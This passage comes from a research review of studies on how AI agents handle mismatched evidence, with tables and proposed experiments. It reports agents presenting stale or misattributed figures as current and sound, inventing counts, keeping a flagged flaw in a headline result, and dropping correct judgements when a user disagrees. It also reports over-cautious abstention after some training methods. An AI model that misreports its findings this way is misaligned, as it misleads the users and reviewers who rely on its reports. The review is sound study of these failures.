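Agents also get evidence from databases and other tools, which often return a value with only a few labels. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, built a system that records an agent's tool calls, then replays the same task with one response changed. They wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault, and tested four models in five configurations.

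In one scenario, the user asked for the most recent figure for India's population. The researchers replaced the tool's 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with 1,210,569,573 from the 2011 census, and left the year in the tool's response. Three of the five agents presented the census figure as current. One of them, Llama 3.3, called the figure "current" but named the 2011 census as its source, so a careful reader could spot the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro said the census was out of date and added a United Nations estimate for 2024.

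Faults that carried no error message were much harder for the agents than visible ones.

| Fault in the tool's response | Scenarios passed, all five agents | Lowest and highest score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures, such as timeouts and denied access | 184 of 200 | 3 and 10 |
| Out-of-date value | 25 of 50 | 4 and 6 |
| Contradictory values | 26 of 50 | 3 and 7 |
| Answer to a different question | 23 of 50 | 1 and 8 |
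| Empty result without an error | 21 of 50 | 1 and 9 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did best overall. It passed eight of the ten scenarios in which the tool answered a different question, but only five of the ten with out-of-date values. With so few scenarios, small differences mean little, and the researchers wrote the faults themselves instead of collecting them from real use. But *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 2,100 runs with four agents. The agents tended to report the failure when a tool refused access, but gave a confident wrong answer in up to 38% of runs when it returned partial data.

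Standard repairs did little to help when a response did not match the question. When Mazumder and Lia made Llama 3.3 repeat failed calls, it passed all ten timeout scenarios, up from three. But with every repair they tried, it still passed only three or four of the ten scenarios with out-of-date values, and two to four of the ten with answers to a different question. None of the repairs compared the date or topic of a response with the question.

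Querying a tool again helps only if the second response is better than the first. Tao and Yin (2026) showed this in *When Tools Silently Lie*, using 24 data-analysis tasks in which the tool first attached values to the wrong labels. They ran each task twice. Agents that started again with clean evidence were right 48 times out of 48, while those that received the same corrupted labels again were never right.

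### Queries that a tool misunderstands

An agent can also create a mismatch through its own query. Many online services let programs filter data by fields such as job title or company size, but accept only certain values for each field. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four similar requests to a commercial service that finds people by their jobs, and the service reported success for all four. A search for "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 results, but the same search for "vice_president" returned none. When they wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma, the service returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no size filter.

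The last response is a near miss caused by the tool. It gives a plausible count of vice presidents at companies of every size, without showing that the service ignored part of the request. The zero is equally misleading because it reflects how the service labels its records rather than how many vice presidents there are.

The researchers then gave 12 models tasks in ordinary English, using live services. One filter accepted at least 18 terms, but its documentation gave only one, "executive", as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the service did not accept. When the researchers added the list of accepted terms to the filter's machine-readable description, the models made this error in none of 89 attempts.

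They also followed some tasks through to the final reply, and 94 of these runs ended with an empty result. The models tried a different term in only 11 of them and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94, the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a number. One reply was "There are no people who work in human resources at US companies." The service listed these people under "hr". Most of the replies contained some caution. One Claude model came close to a proper flag when it explained that an empty result did not mean there were no engineers in the country and suggested that the filter might need a different value.

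In one test, the user asked for certified pre-owned cars, but the service's documentation listed only "used" and "new". In all 23 attempts, the models searched for "used" and got back plausible cars, although the service also accepted an undocumented code for certified ones. Li and colleagues call this change to the question a semantic downgrade. The service's response correctly answers the query, so catching the error requires comparing the query with what the user asked for.

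The tests with models covered only a few services, and the researchers disclose a competing interest, as they are affiliated with the company that runs the gateway they used to reach those services. They also checked 2,501 public interface descriptions from elsewhere. Only 7.5% of the roughly 721,000 parameters in these descriptions had a machine-readable list of accepted values, so the conditions for the problem are common, though its frequency is unknown.

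### When the agent cannot see the date

In the census scenario, the agent could read the year. In the working paper *SARC-DQ*, Besanson (2026) tested what happens when an agent can't see how old its data is. The agent had to decide how much stock to order, and the best quantity depended on the unit price. Some prices were out of date, but the agent never received the part of the record that showed their age. Besanson compared each order with the one the same agent placed when it had the true price.

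In a pilot with 100 scored pairs, the stale price led Claude Sonnet 5 to place a materially worse order 42% of the time, and the agent never flagged a problem with the data. A formula that always used the displayed price placed a materially worse order 43% of the time. The agent therefore probably relied on the price in nearly every case, and the 42% is how often the error was large enough to matter.

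A larger test, which included other hidden defects, compared four Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5. The rate of bad orders was 60% for Haiku 4.5 and 62% for Fable 5, and no model flagged anything. No reader could have known that a normal-looking price was old, so this does not show that the models were careless. At most, they could have said that they did not know the price's date. In a separate test, a simple program with access to the dates caught all 100 stale prices but none of 100 cases in which the unit had silently changed. Mainly because of that gap, it failed to reduce the overall losses as Besanson had predicted.

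In an earlier pilot run with a simpler prompt, stale prices caused no bad orders, but only because the agent's orders barely responded to the price. A test of this kind can therefore make an agent that ignores its evidence look robust.

Showing an agent the age of a tool result helps, but not reliably. In *TRAP* (2026), an agent acted on a very old result in all ten trials when the researchers hid its age, and in six of ten when they showed it.

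### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments were well behind the best available in late 2026. The lazy-grounding study used small or fast models, and AgentCheck included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Stronger models may do better. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task in which the right tool was missing and the agent should have declined to use an unsuitable one. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used the unsuitable tool without saying so, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Claude models declined. This was a single task, chosen as an illustration.

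Newer models still use evidence that does not match the question when tasks are harder. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 210 tasks for a simulated food delivery company whose records filled 235 tables. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8% of the tasks. The researchers report that models often analysed the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong objective, even though the records were consistent and contained no outdated tables. The tasks included no deliberately planted misleading evidence, but the models had to work out which of many similar figures the question referred to.

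## Audits of agents' failed searches and finished reports

When researchers plant a near miss, they learn how an agent handles that piece of evidence, but not how often agents meet such evidence in ordinary work or what mismatches they produce unaided. Auditors examine searches and reports that agents have already finished, look for errors, and try to work out where each one came from. The mismatches they find were not planted, but many auditors look only at failures, so they can estimate what share of failures involve a mismatch but not how often agents fail this way.

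### Failed searches

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight open-weight models on difficult search questions from five existing benchmarks. Every model had the same two tools, one for searching and one for opening pages. Of the 3,288 runs that ended in a gradable answer, 1,674 were wrong. Annotators discarded 431 of these, for example because the question was ambiguous or because several errors were equally to blame. The other 1,243 make up SearchAuditBench.

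For each failed run, an annotator marked the earliest decision that led to the wrong answer and assigned it one of six causes. The table also shows how far through the run that decision typically came.

| Cause | What the agent did | Share of failures | Median position in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Compared, dropped or updated possible answers badly | 27.2% | 50% |
| Search coverage gap | Never looked for the evidence it needed | 22.8% | 40% |
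| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that broke a condition in the question | 19.1% | 84% |
| Unverified source reliance | Trusted a snippet or weak source without checking it | 16.5% | 59% |
| Entity-relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, role, time or thing | 11.3% | 62% |
| Unsupported answer | Guessed, with no better explanation for the error | 3.0% | 100% |

Constraint neglect and misbinding are the categories closest to definitional mismatch, and together they account for 30.5% of the failures. Confusing two people with the same name, or giving a figure for the wrong year, would usually count as one of these. But misbinding also includes reversing a relation, such as which of two firms bought the other, and constraint neglect also includes dismissing evidence that plainly contradicts the answer. Some mismatches also belong in other categories. If an agent took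 a figure from a search snippet without opening the page that gave its date, the annotator would probably have classified the failure as unverified source reliance. The annotator assigned each run only one cause, so a mismatch that followed an earlier mistake is not counted. The true share of mismatches could therefore be higher or lower than 30.5%.

One question in the set asks for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any cube that is the sum of two positive cubes. The model OpenResearcher first considered 1729, which equals both 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³, but rejected it because it is not a cube. Later it reasoned that quizzes often use "cube number" loosely, and it answered 1729. Its final answer called 1729 the smallest "integer" with the property, without telling the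 reader that the model had dropped the requirement that the number be a cube.

Two-thirds of the cases of neglect began in the last third of the run. By then, the agent may have lost track of the question, or it may have little budget left to look for a better answer. The definition of neglect also explains part of this pattern, since an agent can't accept an unsuitable candidate until it has found one.

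In a quarter of all failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in something the agent had retrieved, usually before the decisive error. Some of these matches may be coincidences, especially when the answer is a short number. Still, they suggest that many of the agents would have gained more from using their evidence better than from searching further.

Among the eight agents, those that searched more had a smaller share of failures from coverage gaps (correlation −0.88). Candidate mismanagement and constraint neglect made up more than half of the failures of the agents that searched most. This does not show that extra searching causes neglect, because the shares must add up to 100%. When one cause becomes rarer, the shares of the others rise even if they are no more frequent.

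The annotators recorded neglect in about 7% of all 3,288 gradable runs and misbinding in about 4%. These rates come from puzzles that benchmark designers made deliberately hard, and they exclude the 431 discarded runs.

The labels are uncertain because only one person judged each case, so Liang and colleagues have no measure of how far two people would agree. Claude Opus 4.6 first suggested likely errors and causes, then four members of the research team divided up the runs and accepted or changed its suggestions. The fact-checking annotators in MISSCI agreed only moderately on how to classify a mismatch, and Liang and colleagues' categories look no easier to separate. GPT-5.5, which was told that each run had failed, named the same cause as the annotator in 54.8% of cases with the best method tested. Some of the disagreement may come from debatable labels rather than mistakes by GPT-5.5.

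*K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 questions that require searching Korean websites. GPT-5.5, the best model, answered 45.7% correctly. *K-BROWSECOMP* sorts the models' errors into nine types, including two that overlap with categories in SearchAuditBench. In one, a model loses track of constraints and finds partial matches but no answer that meets every condition. In the other, it chooses the wrong source or candidate from relevant results.

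K-BrowseComp also includes two types of failure that have no separate category in SearchAuditBench. The first is failing to recognise rare names, old names and spelling variants. In record linkage, this is a missed match, whereas confusing two namesakes is a false match. The second is misreading tables and lists. For example, a model that reads a figure from the row above the right one will report a correct number for the wrong item.

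Lee and colleagues give counts only for 100 further questions, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to exploit these weaknesses. Misread tables and lists accounted for 59 of them, lost constraints for 21, unrecognised names for 8 and wrong selections for 6, with some questions counted more than once. Claude Opus 4.7 also assigned the labels, and a question stayed in the set only if two smaller models got it wrong. The counts therefore show which traps worked, but not how often agents make each error on questions that weren't designed to cause it.

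### Investment memos

These benchmark questions have one short answer, but people often ask agents for reports with dozens of figures. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four agents write 1,440 memos covering 30 companies over 12 quarters. The agents had to rely only on the official company documents they received for each quarter, with no web search, so any mismatch had to arise as they read the documents or wrote the memo.

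The researchers split the memos into 77,272 claims and used a program to check each one against the same documents. The program first tested whether evidence matched the claim in company, period, metric definition, accounting basis, scope and unit, which are nearly the same qualifiers that set the scope of a question. The program marked a claim as refuted only when matching evidence contradicted it. If the documents had a figure only for another period, the program did not count that mismatch alone as a contradiction.

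| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim, if errors were independent | Memos with a refuted claim, observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% | 3.0 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% | 1.5 |

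Fewer than 2% of claims were refuted, but around four in ten memos contained at least one refuted claim. If each of a memo's *n* claims has the same independent probability *p* of being refuted, the probability that the memo contains at least one refuted claim is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Codex, with *p* = 0.0177 and *n* = 63.2, this is about 68%.

The observed figure for Codex was only 36.9% because its errors came in clusters. Twenty-five of its 360 memos had six or more refuted claims, partly because Codex repeated errors within a memo. In a memo on the retailer Home Depot, it wrote in three sections that growth in comparable sales was "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. False "not disclosed" statements made up 132 of Codex's 402 refuted claims. They closely resemble over-flagging, since the agent reported a gap in its evidence that did not exist. Claude Code and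 DeepSeek made no such errors, and Qwen made two.

Reviewers checked 200 of the refuted claims and agreed with the program on 188, so false alarms account for little of the finding that about four in ten memos contain an error. The number of errors the program missed is less clear, because the paper describes a second check, on claims marked as verified, but has placeholders such as "[Y1]" in place of the results. The reported share of verified claims, 37% to 47% depending on the agent, therefore has no published error rate. The program also marked 27% to 42% of claims as only partially verified.

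The Home Depot memo suggests that some mismatches did get through. Its section on the latest quarter gives total sales of $39.7 billion but larger figures for three product lines: $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. These three figures add up to $153.2 billion, close to Home Depot's full-year sales of $159.5 billion, so they are almost certainly annual. The program marked the three claims as partially verified rather than refuted because one of the two numbers in each claim matched the documents. It marked the memo's operating cash flow of $19.8 billion as fully verified, though that is probably an annual figure too.

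These are clear near misses because only the period is wrong. A program whose rules specifically covered the period still failed to refute them. Luo and colleagues also found the reverse problem, in which the program compared a correct quarterly figure with annual evidence.

Some of the refuted claims contain errors like the one in the Japanese smartphone example, but the researchers did not count these separately. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found that agents sometimes confused different financial measures, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow, which is usually what remains of operating cash flow after capital spending. The researchers call these "concept" errors. The practitioner also found claims about events after the reporting period. The program may mark these as unverified rather than refuted because nothing in the documents contradicts them,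 so the refuted share of 1.2% to 1.8% may understate how often the claims were wrong.

### Real numbers and papers in the wrong place

Research agents leave files that show where their numbers came from. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used these files to investigate whether unsupported numbers in agent-written scientific papers were invented or were real values in the wrong place. They checked papers by nine agents, each of which had attempted follow-ups to 15 recent studies. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions for research integrity.

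Of the 256 numbers that annotators examined in 18 submissions, 211 were reported results. The annotators traced 158 of these to the right source. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but described something other than what the submission claimed, and six had no source there. Misattributed values made up 89% of the unsupported results, or 81% after weighting for how the team drew the sample. Some of the six values without a source seemed to come from earlier literature or unsaved calculations, so the agent did not necessarily invent them.

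| What the paper reported | What the value was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of the error in a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline it was compared with |
| An average over three runs | The result of one run |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A timing of 1.57 seconds |

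The first three are definitional mismatches, in which the statistic, the method or the number of runs differs. The last looks more like a coincidence, since a timing has nothing to do with the overhead. In the study, a program that simply searched the files for matching numbers accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported results.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also compares what the numbers describe. Let *C* be the set of words around a number in the paper, and *E* the set of words in the label and file path of a matching value. The score is

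|*C* ∩ *E*| ÷ (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|),

where the bars count the words in a set. If *C* has ten words, *E* has five and they share four, there are 11 different words in total, and the score is 4 ÷ (√11 × √10), or about 0.38. The checker certifies a number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and is higher than the scores of up to ten nearby decoys. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. They guard against certifying a number merely because the files are full of similar values with similar labels.

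The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and annotators had traced 78 of those to the right source. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same extracts as the annotators and recognised 95% of the sound results, far more than the checker did. But it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed results, so reading the evidence did not reliably stop it from accepting a real number under the wrong description.

The checker is too cautious to be used alone to flag unsound results. In a sample the team had set aside for testing, it declined to certify 31 results, 19 of which were sound. If an agent warned readers about every uncertified result, most of its warnings would be wrong.

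The agents differed in how much of their work the checker could trace. Across 99 submissions, it certified an average of 76% of the numbers from one OpenAI agent and 63% from another, but only 8% to 17% from each of the other seven agents. In the labelled sample, it had recognised sound results about as often for one of the OpenAI agents as for the rest, so the gap probably reflects real differences in reporting. But a low certification rate does not mean that most of an agent's numbers were wrong.

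Citations show a similar pattern. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), agents used medical databases to tackle unsettled biomedical questions. Of their 4,863 citations, 99.3% led to a real paper, but an AI judged that 15.9% of those did not support the claim. A judge from a different model family put the share at 10.6%. No medical experts checked these verdicts, so the gap between the two figures gives some idea of the uncertainty.

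One agent wrote that the efficacy of an mRNA vaccine against symptomatic COVID-19 remained about 91%. The claim was roughly correct and the text named the right trial, but the citation led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The 15.9% presumably includes both irrelevant citations like this one and near misses, where the paper was on the right subject but studied different patients or outcomes. The headline figures do not separate the two. Invented references may be rare in some fields, but Jeong cites a study of mathematical writing by AI in which almost 54% of the references were fabricated.

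### Disclosure and its limits

An agent can also disclose a substitution and still produce a poor result. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 100 tasks based mostly on published studies. Each agent planned the research, searched the literature, ran an analysis, wrote a report and reviewed it. One task concerned the climate impact of argan oil, which the original study measured in greenhouse gas emissions per litre.

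The model GLM-5.2 could not readily find how much energy it takes to extract the oil mechanically. It used figures for rapeseed and coconut instead, chose its own values for transport and roasting, and listed the substitution as a limitation. Its conclusion scored 0.4 out of 1 for agreement with the published one. Fei and colleagues blame the search, because the agent gave up after a paywall blocked the original study and never consulted the standard environmental databases.

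The agent was honest about using a similar figure in place of the one it needed, but it had no evidence that the substitution was sound. A range would have been more useful, showing how much the result changed if, for example, argan oil took twice as much energy to extract as rapeseed oil. It is unclear how much of the error came from the borrowed figures, because the agent's own assumptions about transport and roasting also affected the result.

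In another task, about digital technology in small businesses, GLM-5.2 listed five limitations but omitted the more basic one that its report ranked barriers to adopting technology, whereas the original study had measured prediction error. Fei and colleagues treat this as an undisclosed change of question. But Claude Sonnet 5 also measured adoption on the same task, and the agents saw only the background and the unresolved problem, not the published findings, so they may never have known that prediction error was the target. If so, the task was ambiguous and the agents did not knowingly replace one measure with another.

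The same doubt makes one of the study's most striking figures too uncertain to use as a rate of definitional mismatch. In 68.1% of 800 runs, an AI judge reported that the agent chose a measure that did not fit the research objective. The judge agreed well with human experts across all 45 types of failure in a sample of 50 runs (an agreement score of 0.75), but the researchers do not report its agreement on this type alone.

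Where an agent puts a warning also matters. One agent forecast the energy demand of heating and cooling systems and reported that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its self-review, it noted that the network had barely learned anything and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". But it left the 22.4% in the abstract, where someone who read no further would accept it without seeing the warning. In 82.5% of the runs, according to the AI judge, agents identified a serious flaw during self-review but did not correct it.

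## Why a model that notices a mismatch may still answer

A model can record a problem and then carry on as if it had not. Tongyi wrote that a figure looked like a molecular weight, then used it to pick the wrong compound, and Wang and colleagues found that models chose the lure on 20.3% of questions where they had correctly judged the near-miss passage inapplicable. The right remedy depends on the cause, and there are three main explanations, each with its own predictions:

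- The model does not represent the mismatch. Nothing in its internal activity would then distinguish a matching passage from a near miss, and telling it to act on its doubts would not help.
- The model represents the mismatch, but this has no effect on the answer. Researchers could then detect the mismatch in its internal activity even on questions it gets wrong, and strengthening that signal should change the answers.
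- The model learned that answering pays. If training gave no credit for abstaining, a guess could only help. A new reward or instruction should then make the model abstain more often, even if it notices no more than before.

The last two are compatible, because one describes what happens inside the model and the other describes how training made it that way.

### Noticing that information is missing

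*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured noticing and abstaining separately, using questions that lack a necessary fact. In one, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark and eats two slices herself. The model is asked how many slices remain but not told how many the whole pizza had.

The researchers tested two open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Another language model judged whether the working mentioned the missing information and whether the tested model abstained in its final answer. These judgements agreed with human labels about 96% of the time on samples of 300 responses.

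| Model | Version | Noticed | Abstained | Abstained when it had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Told to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Rewarded for abstaining | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | Original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
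| Qwen3 30B | Told to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | Rewarded for abstaining | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

The original DeepSeek model failed to abstain on 81.4% of these questions. In about a third of those failures, it noticed that information was missing but answered anyway. For Qwen3, the share was about 40%. In most failures, then, the model did not notice the missing information, at least as far as its written reasoning shows. These shares assume that a model abstained only when it had noticed the missing information, which was true of all 200 abstaining responses that annotators checked.

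The best evidence here for the training-based explanation is the effect of the prompt, which told the models to check whether they had all the necessary information and to say so if they did not. With the prompt, DeepSeek noticed the problem only 11 percentage points more often, but when it did notice, it abstained 93% of the time instead of 41%. Evidently, DeepSeek could already act on what it noticed without the prompt, but usually didn't.

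Changing the reward had a similar effect. Gu and colleagues gave the models 1 point for abstaining on an unanswerable question or solving an answerable one, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 for abstaining on an answerable question. Both models then abstained far more often, but they also noticed mismatches more often, so the new reward did more than make them likelier to abstain after noticing one. For Qwen3, the paper gives the rate of noticing after this training as 69.4% in one place and 77.8% in another. The model abstained in about 92% of the cases it noticed if the lower figure is correct, and about 82% if the higher one is.

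Gu and colleagues propose Judge-Then-Solve, a method that requires the model to begin with a verdict on whether the question is answerable. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning and abstain. The training rewards answers that agree with the verdict, so the method itself partly explains a figure near 100% in the last column. With this training, Qwen3 noticed the missing information no more often than with the prompt alone, and it still missed more than a quarter of the cases.

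The method also made the models too cautious. On answerable questions, DeepSeek's share of correct answers fell from 91.8% to 86.8%, and Qwen3's from 97.5% to 93.4%. The prompt reduced these shares less, to 89.1% for DeepSeek and 94.0% for Qwen3.

A near miss may be harder to handle than the pizza question, because the model does not have to invent a value. The written working is also an imperfect measure of noticing, because a model may notice a problem without writing it down, or write "wait, is that given?" out of habit.

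### Naming a flaw and accepting the claim

A similar gap appears when models judge claims about cause and effect. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each short scenario with a causal claim. In one case, countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates, and the claim is that eating more chocolate produces more laureates. National wealth could explain both. When given this explanation, GPT-4o agreed that wealth drives both but still concluded that the evidence "weakly supports a positive relationship". This resembles a definitional mismatch, because the evidence measures whether two things occur together and the claim is about what would happen if one of them changed.

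Given 1,000 cases that each contained a flaw, five models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of them. In 48% to 55% of all cases, the models named the flaw but gave a final answer that did not reflect it. This was 54% to 66% of the cases in which they named the flaw.

Those rates may not apply to other cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B both named the flaw without acting on it in about half of all cases in the first set, but on a different set of 1,360 flawed claims, Claude accepted only 1.5% and Llama 15.1%. Differences in the cases or in how strictly they were scored must account for much of this gap. Some of the official answers are also debatable. All six models in one comparison agreed that Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s came from creating money to cover deficits. Geng and colleagues count this as an error because the scenario does not compare that policy with alternatives,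 but a model that accepts a standard historical explanation has not clearly ignored a flaw.

In another of their tests, models abandoned correct judgements when a user disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up 75.2% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%, while GPT-5.2 gave up only 12.7%. The models had just judged the claims correctly, so a failure to notice the flaw cannot explain the reversals. Training that rewards agreement with users could explain them, although this test did not vary the training.

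### A signal for impossible questions

Written answers cannot show whether a model detects a problem that it never mentions, so Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, examined the models' internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If two kinds of prompt tend to produce different points, the direction from the average point of one kind to the average point of the other may separate them.

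The prompts came in matched pairs, one answerable and one impossible. There were 800 pairs about maths and 800 about computer code. One of the impossible prompts asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, yet a model may answer 0. For each of 11 open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, Du and Hu found the direction as follows:

1. They recorded the model's internal state at the end of each prompt, before it wrote anything.
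2. They removed the 100 directions in which the answerable prompts varied most, because these mainly reflect topic and wording.
3. They subtracted the average state for answerable prompts, *μ*ₐ, from the average for impossible ones, *μ*ᵤ, and scaled the result to length 1: *d* = (*μ*ᵤ − *μ*ₐ) / ‖*μ*ᵤ − *μ*ₐ‖.
4. They scored new prompts by how closely their states pointed along *d*.

The scores separated impossible prompts from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.939. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen impossible prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The lowest AUC for any model and subject was 0.841. For these prompts, the models represented the problem before they began to answer.

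Du and Hu then compared this direction with the one associated with refusing harmful requests, which they found from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.087. They conclude that the models recognise impossibility, but that their mechanism for refusing harmful requests does not respond to it.

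That conclusion depends on safety refusal being the right comparison, and telling someone that a cotangent is undefined is very different from declining to help with a crime. In the four models that Du and Hu examined most closely, none of the sampled responses to impossible prompts was an explicit refusal. But by their reported counts, the models acknowledged in some other way that the problem had no valid answer in 184 of 386 responses. The recognition signal could therefore have influenced many answers without involving safety refusal.

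Some failures may also occur because the signal is weak, rather than because the model doesn't use it. Du and Hu found a third direction by comparing impossible prompts whose flaw the model acknowledged with those it answered without doing so. The average cosine between this direction and the recognition direction was about 0.4, which implies that the signal tended to be stronger when the model acknowledged the flaw.

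### Steering along the signal

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Du and Hu added multiples of the recognition direction to a model's internal state as it wrote, a technique called steering. Stronger steering made Mistral 7B wrongly treat more answerable code questions as invalid. At the four strengths tested, the increases were 2, 2, 13 and 35 percentage points after subtracting the effect of a random direction. On impossible code questions whose flaw Mistral had acknowledged, subtracting the recognition direction made it give an ordinary answer 44 points more often than with a random direction. The corresponding effects on maths were 33 and 38 points. Results for the other three models were less consistent, partly because strong steering often made their output gibberish.

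Both tests turned good responses into bad ones. A more useful test for preventing errors is whether strengthening the signal stops a model from answering impossible questions. A coarser analysis of 16 models suggests that it helps somewhat. At the best steering strength for each model, the rate of invented answers fell by an average of 13 percentage points on maths and 9 on code. These figures do not subtract the effect of steering in a random direction. If models failed only because they did not use the signal, one would expect a larger improvement, though steering is a crude way to strengthen the signal.

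The separation from safety refusal existed before instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. In six comparisons of models before and after this training, the cosine rose by an average of only 0.037. The recognition signal was also present beforehand, with an average AUC of 0.977 on maths. The later training could still have influenced how often the models acted on that signal.

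All these results concern formal impossibility, where the rules of maths or a programming language are enough to show that no valid answer exists, but near-miss evidence does not break any such rule.

Du and Hu also tried steering on 800 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, where the passage contains the answer to one question but not the other. These pairs are closer to near misses, and the effects were weaker. Adding the direction made models treat answerable questions as unanswerable 4 to 24 points more often. Du and Hu could not reliably measure the effect of subtracting it, because the four models had correctly abstained on only zero, one, two and four of the unanswerable test questions. Across the 16 models, strengthening the signal reduced invented answers by an average of only 0.4 points. These results mean that the evidence from maths and code cannot settle the matter for search agents,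 although, as Du and Hu point out, the models may still have recognised that the answer was missing.

### The Moses illusion and attribute substitution

People make similar mistakes. In 1981, the psychologists Erickson and Mattson reported that people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" tend to answer "two", even if they know that the Ark was Noah's. In their first experiment, which used only four such questions, people gave this kind of answer about 52% of the time.

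The leading explanation is that people check a question only roughly against what they remember. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God and have stories involving water, so the question seems right. The illusion disappears if the question names Nixon instead. A shared name can also cause the illusion. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* reports that people usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first stepped onto the moon, even though they know he was a jazz musician.

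In 2002, Kahneman and Frederick described a broader pattern they called attribute substitution, in which someone who needs to judge one thing judges a related thing that comes to mind more easily, often without realising it. A person asked how well a candidate would govern might instead judge how confident the candidate looks. In their account, a quick mental process proposes an answer, and a slower one may correct it but often doesn't. An agent that reports a share of web traffic as a share of phones fits this description well, except that its substitute may come from a search engine rather than from memory.

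The likeness suggests that models will make more errors when the evidence shares more features with the question, which researchers can test. They should also test whether a warning helps a model tell good evidence from bad or only makes it more suspicious. In one set of experiments, drawing people's attention to the wrong name made them more likely to call a question distorted, but no better at telling distorted questions from sound ones.

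People and models may fail for different reasons. Most people who fall for the Moses question seem not to notice the error, whereas some of the models wrote down the problem and answered anyway. Any system that relies on similarity could confuse Moses with Noah, however it works inside. Some effects on people also have no obvious equivalent in models. Song and Schwarz, in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, found that people noticed the distortion more often when the print was hard to read, but a language model that receives only text gets no information about the typeface.

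### An experiment on near-miss evidence

No single explanation fits all of these results. In the study by Gu and colleagues, most failures occurred because models did not notice the problem, but the effect of the prompt suggests a learned tendency to answer. Du and Hu show that a model can represent a problem and still answer, but they show this only for formal impossibility. None of these experiments shows which explanation applies when a true passage describes the wrong year.

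A suitable experiment could pair one passage with two questions. The passage might give the 1998 minimum wage in a region invented so that the model could not answer from memory. One question would ask about 1998 and the other about 1997. Some matching passages should also mention an irrelevant second year, such as a publication date, so that two different years would not reveal a mismatch. The researchers would look for a direction that separates matching from mismatched pairs, then test it on mismatches of place or entity that they had not used to find it.

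The important cases are those where the model reports the 1998 wage for 1997 without flagging the mismatch. If the direction separates flagged mismatches, but not these unflagged ones, from matching pairs, the model probably failed to represent the mismatch. If the signal is as strong here as in flagged cases, the model represented the mismatch but did not act on it. Steering should then increase flags more on mismatched pairs than on matching ones.

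The researchers could test the role of rewards by training two copies of the model on the same examples and rewarding only one for flagging mismatches. If that copy flagged more often while the signal stayed the same in both, the reward would have changed how the model used the information rather than whether it had it.

With a search agent, the researchers would need to measure the mismatch signal when the agent reads the page and again when it writes the answer, which may be many searches later. The signal could fade in between. If it does, reminding the agent of the original question just before it answers might help more than retraining it.

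## Checks added without retraining the model

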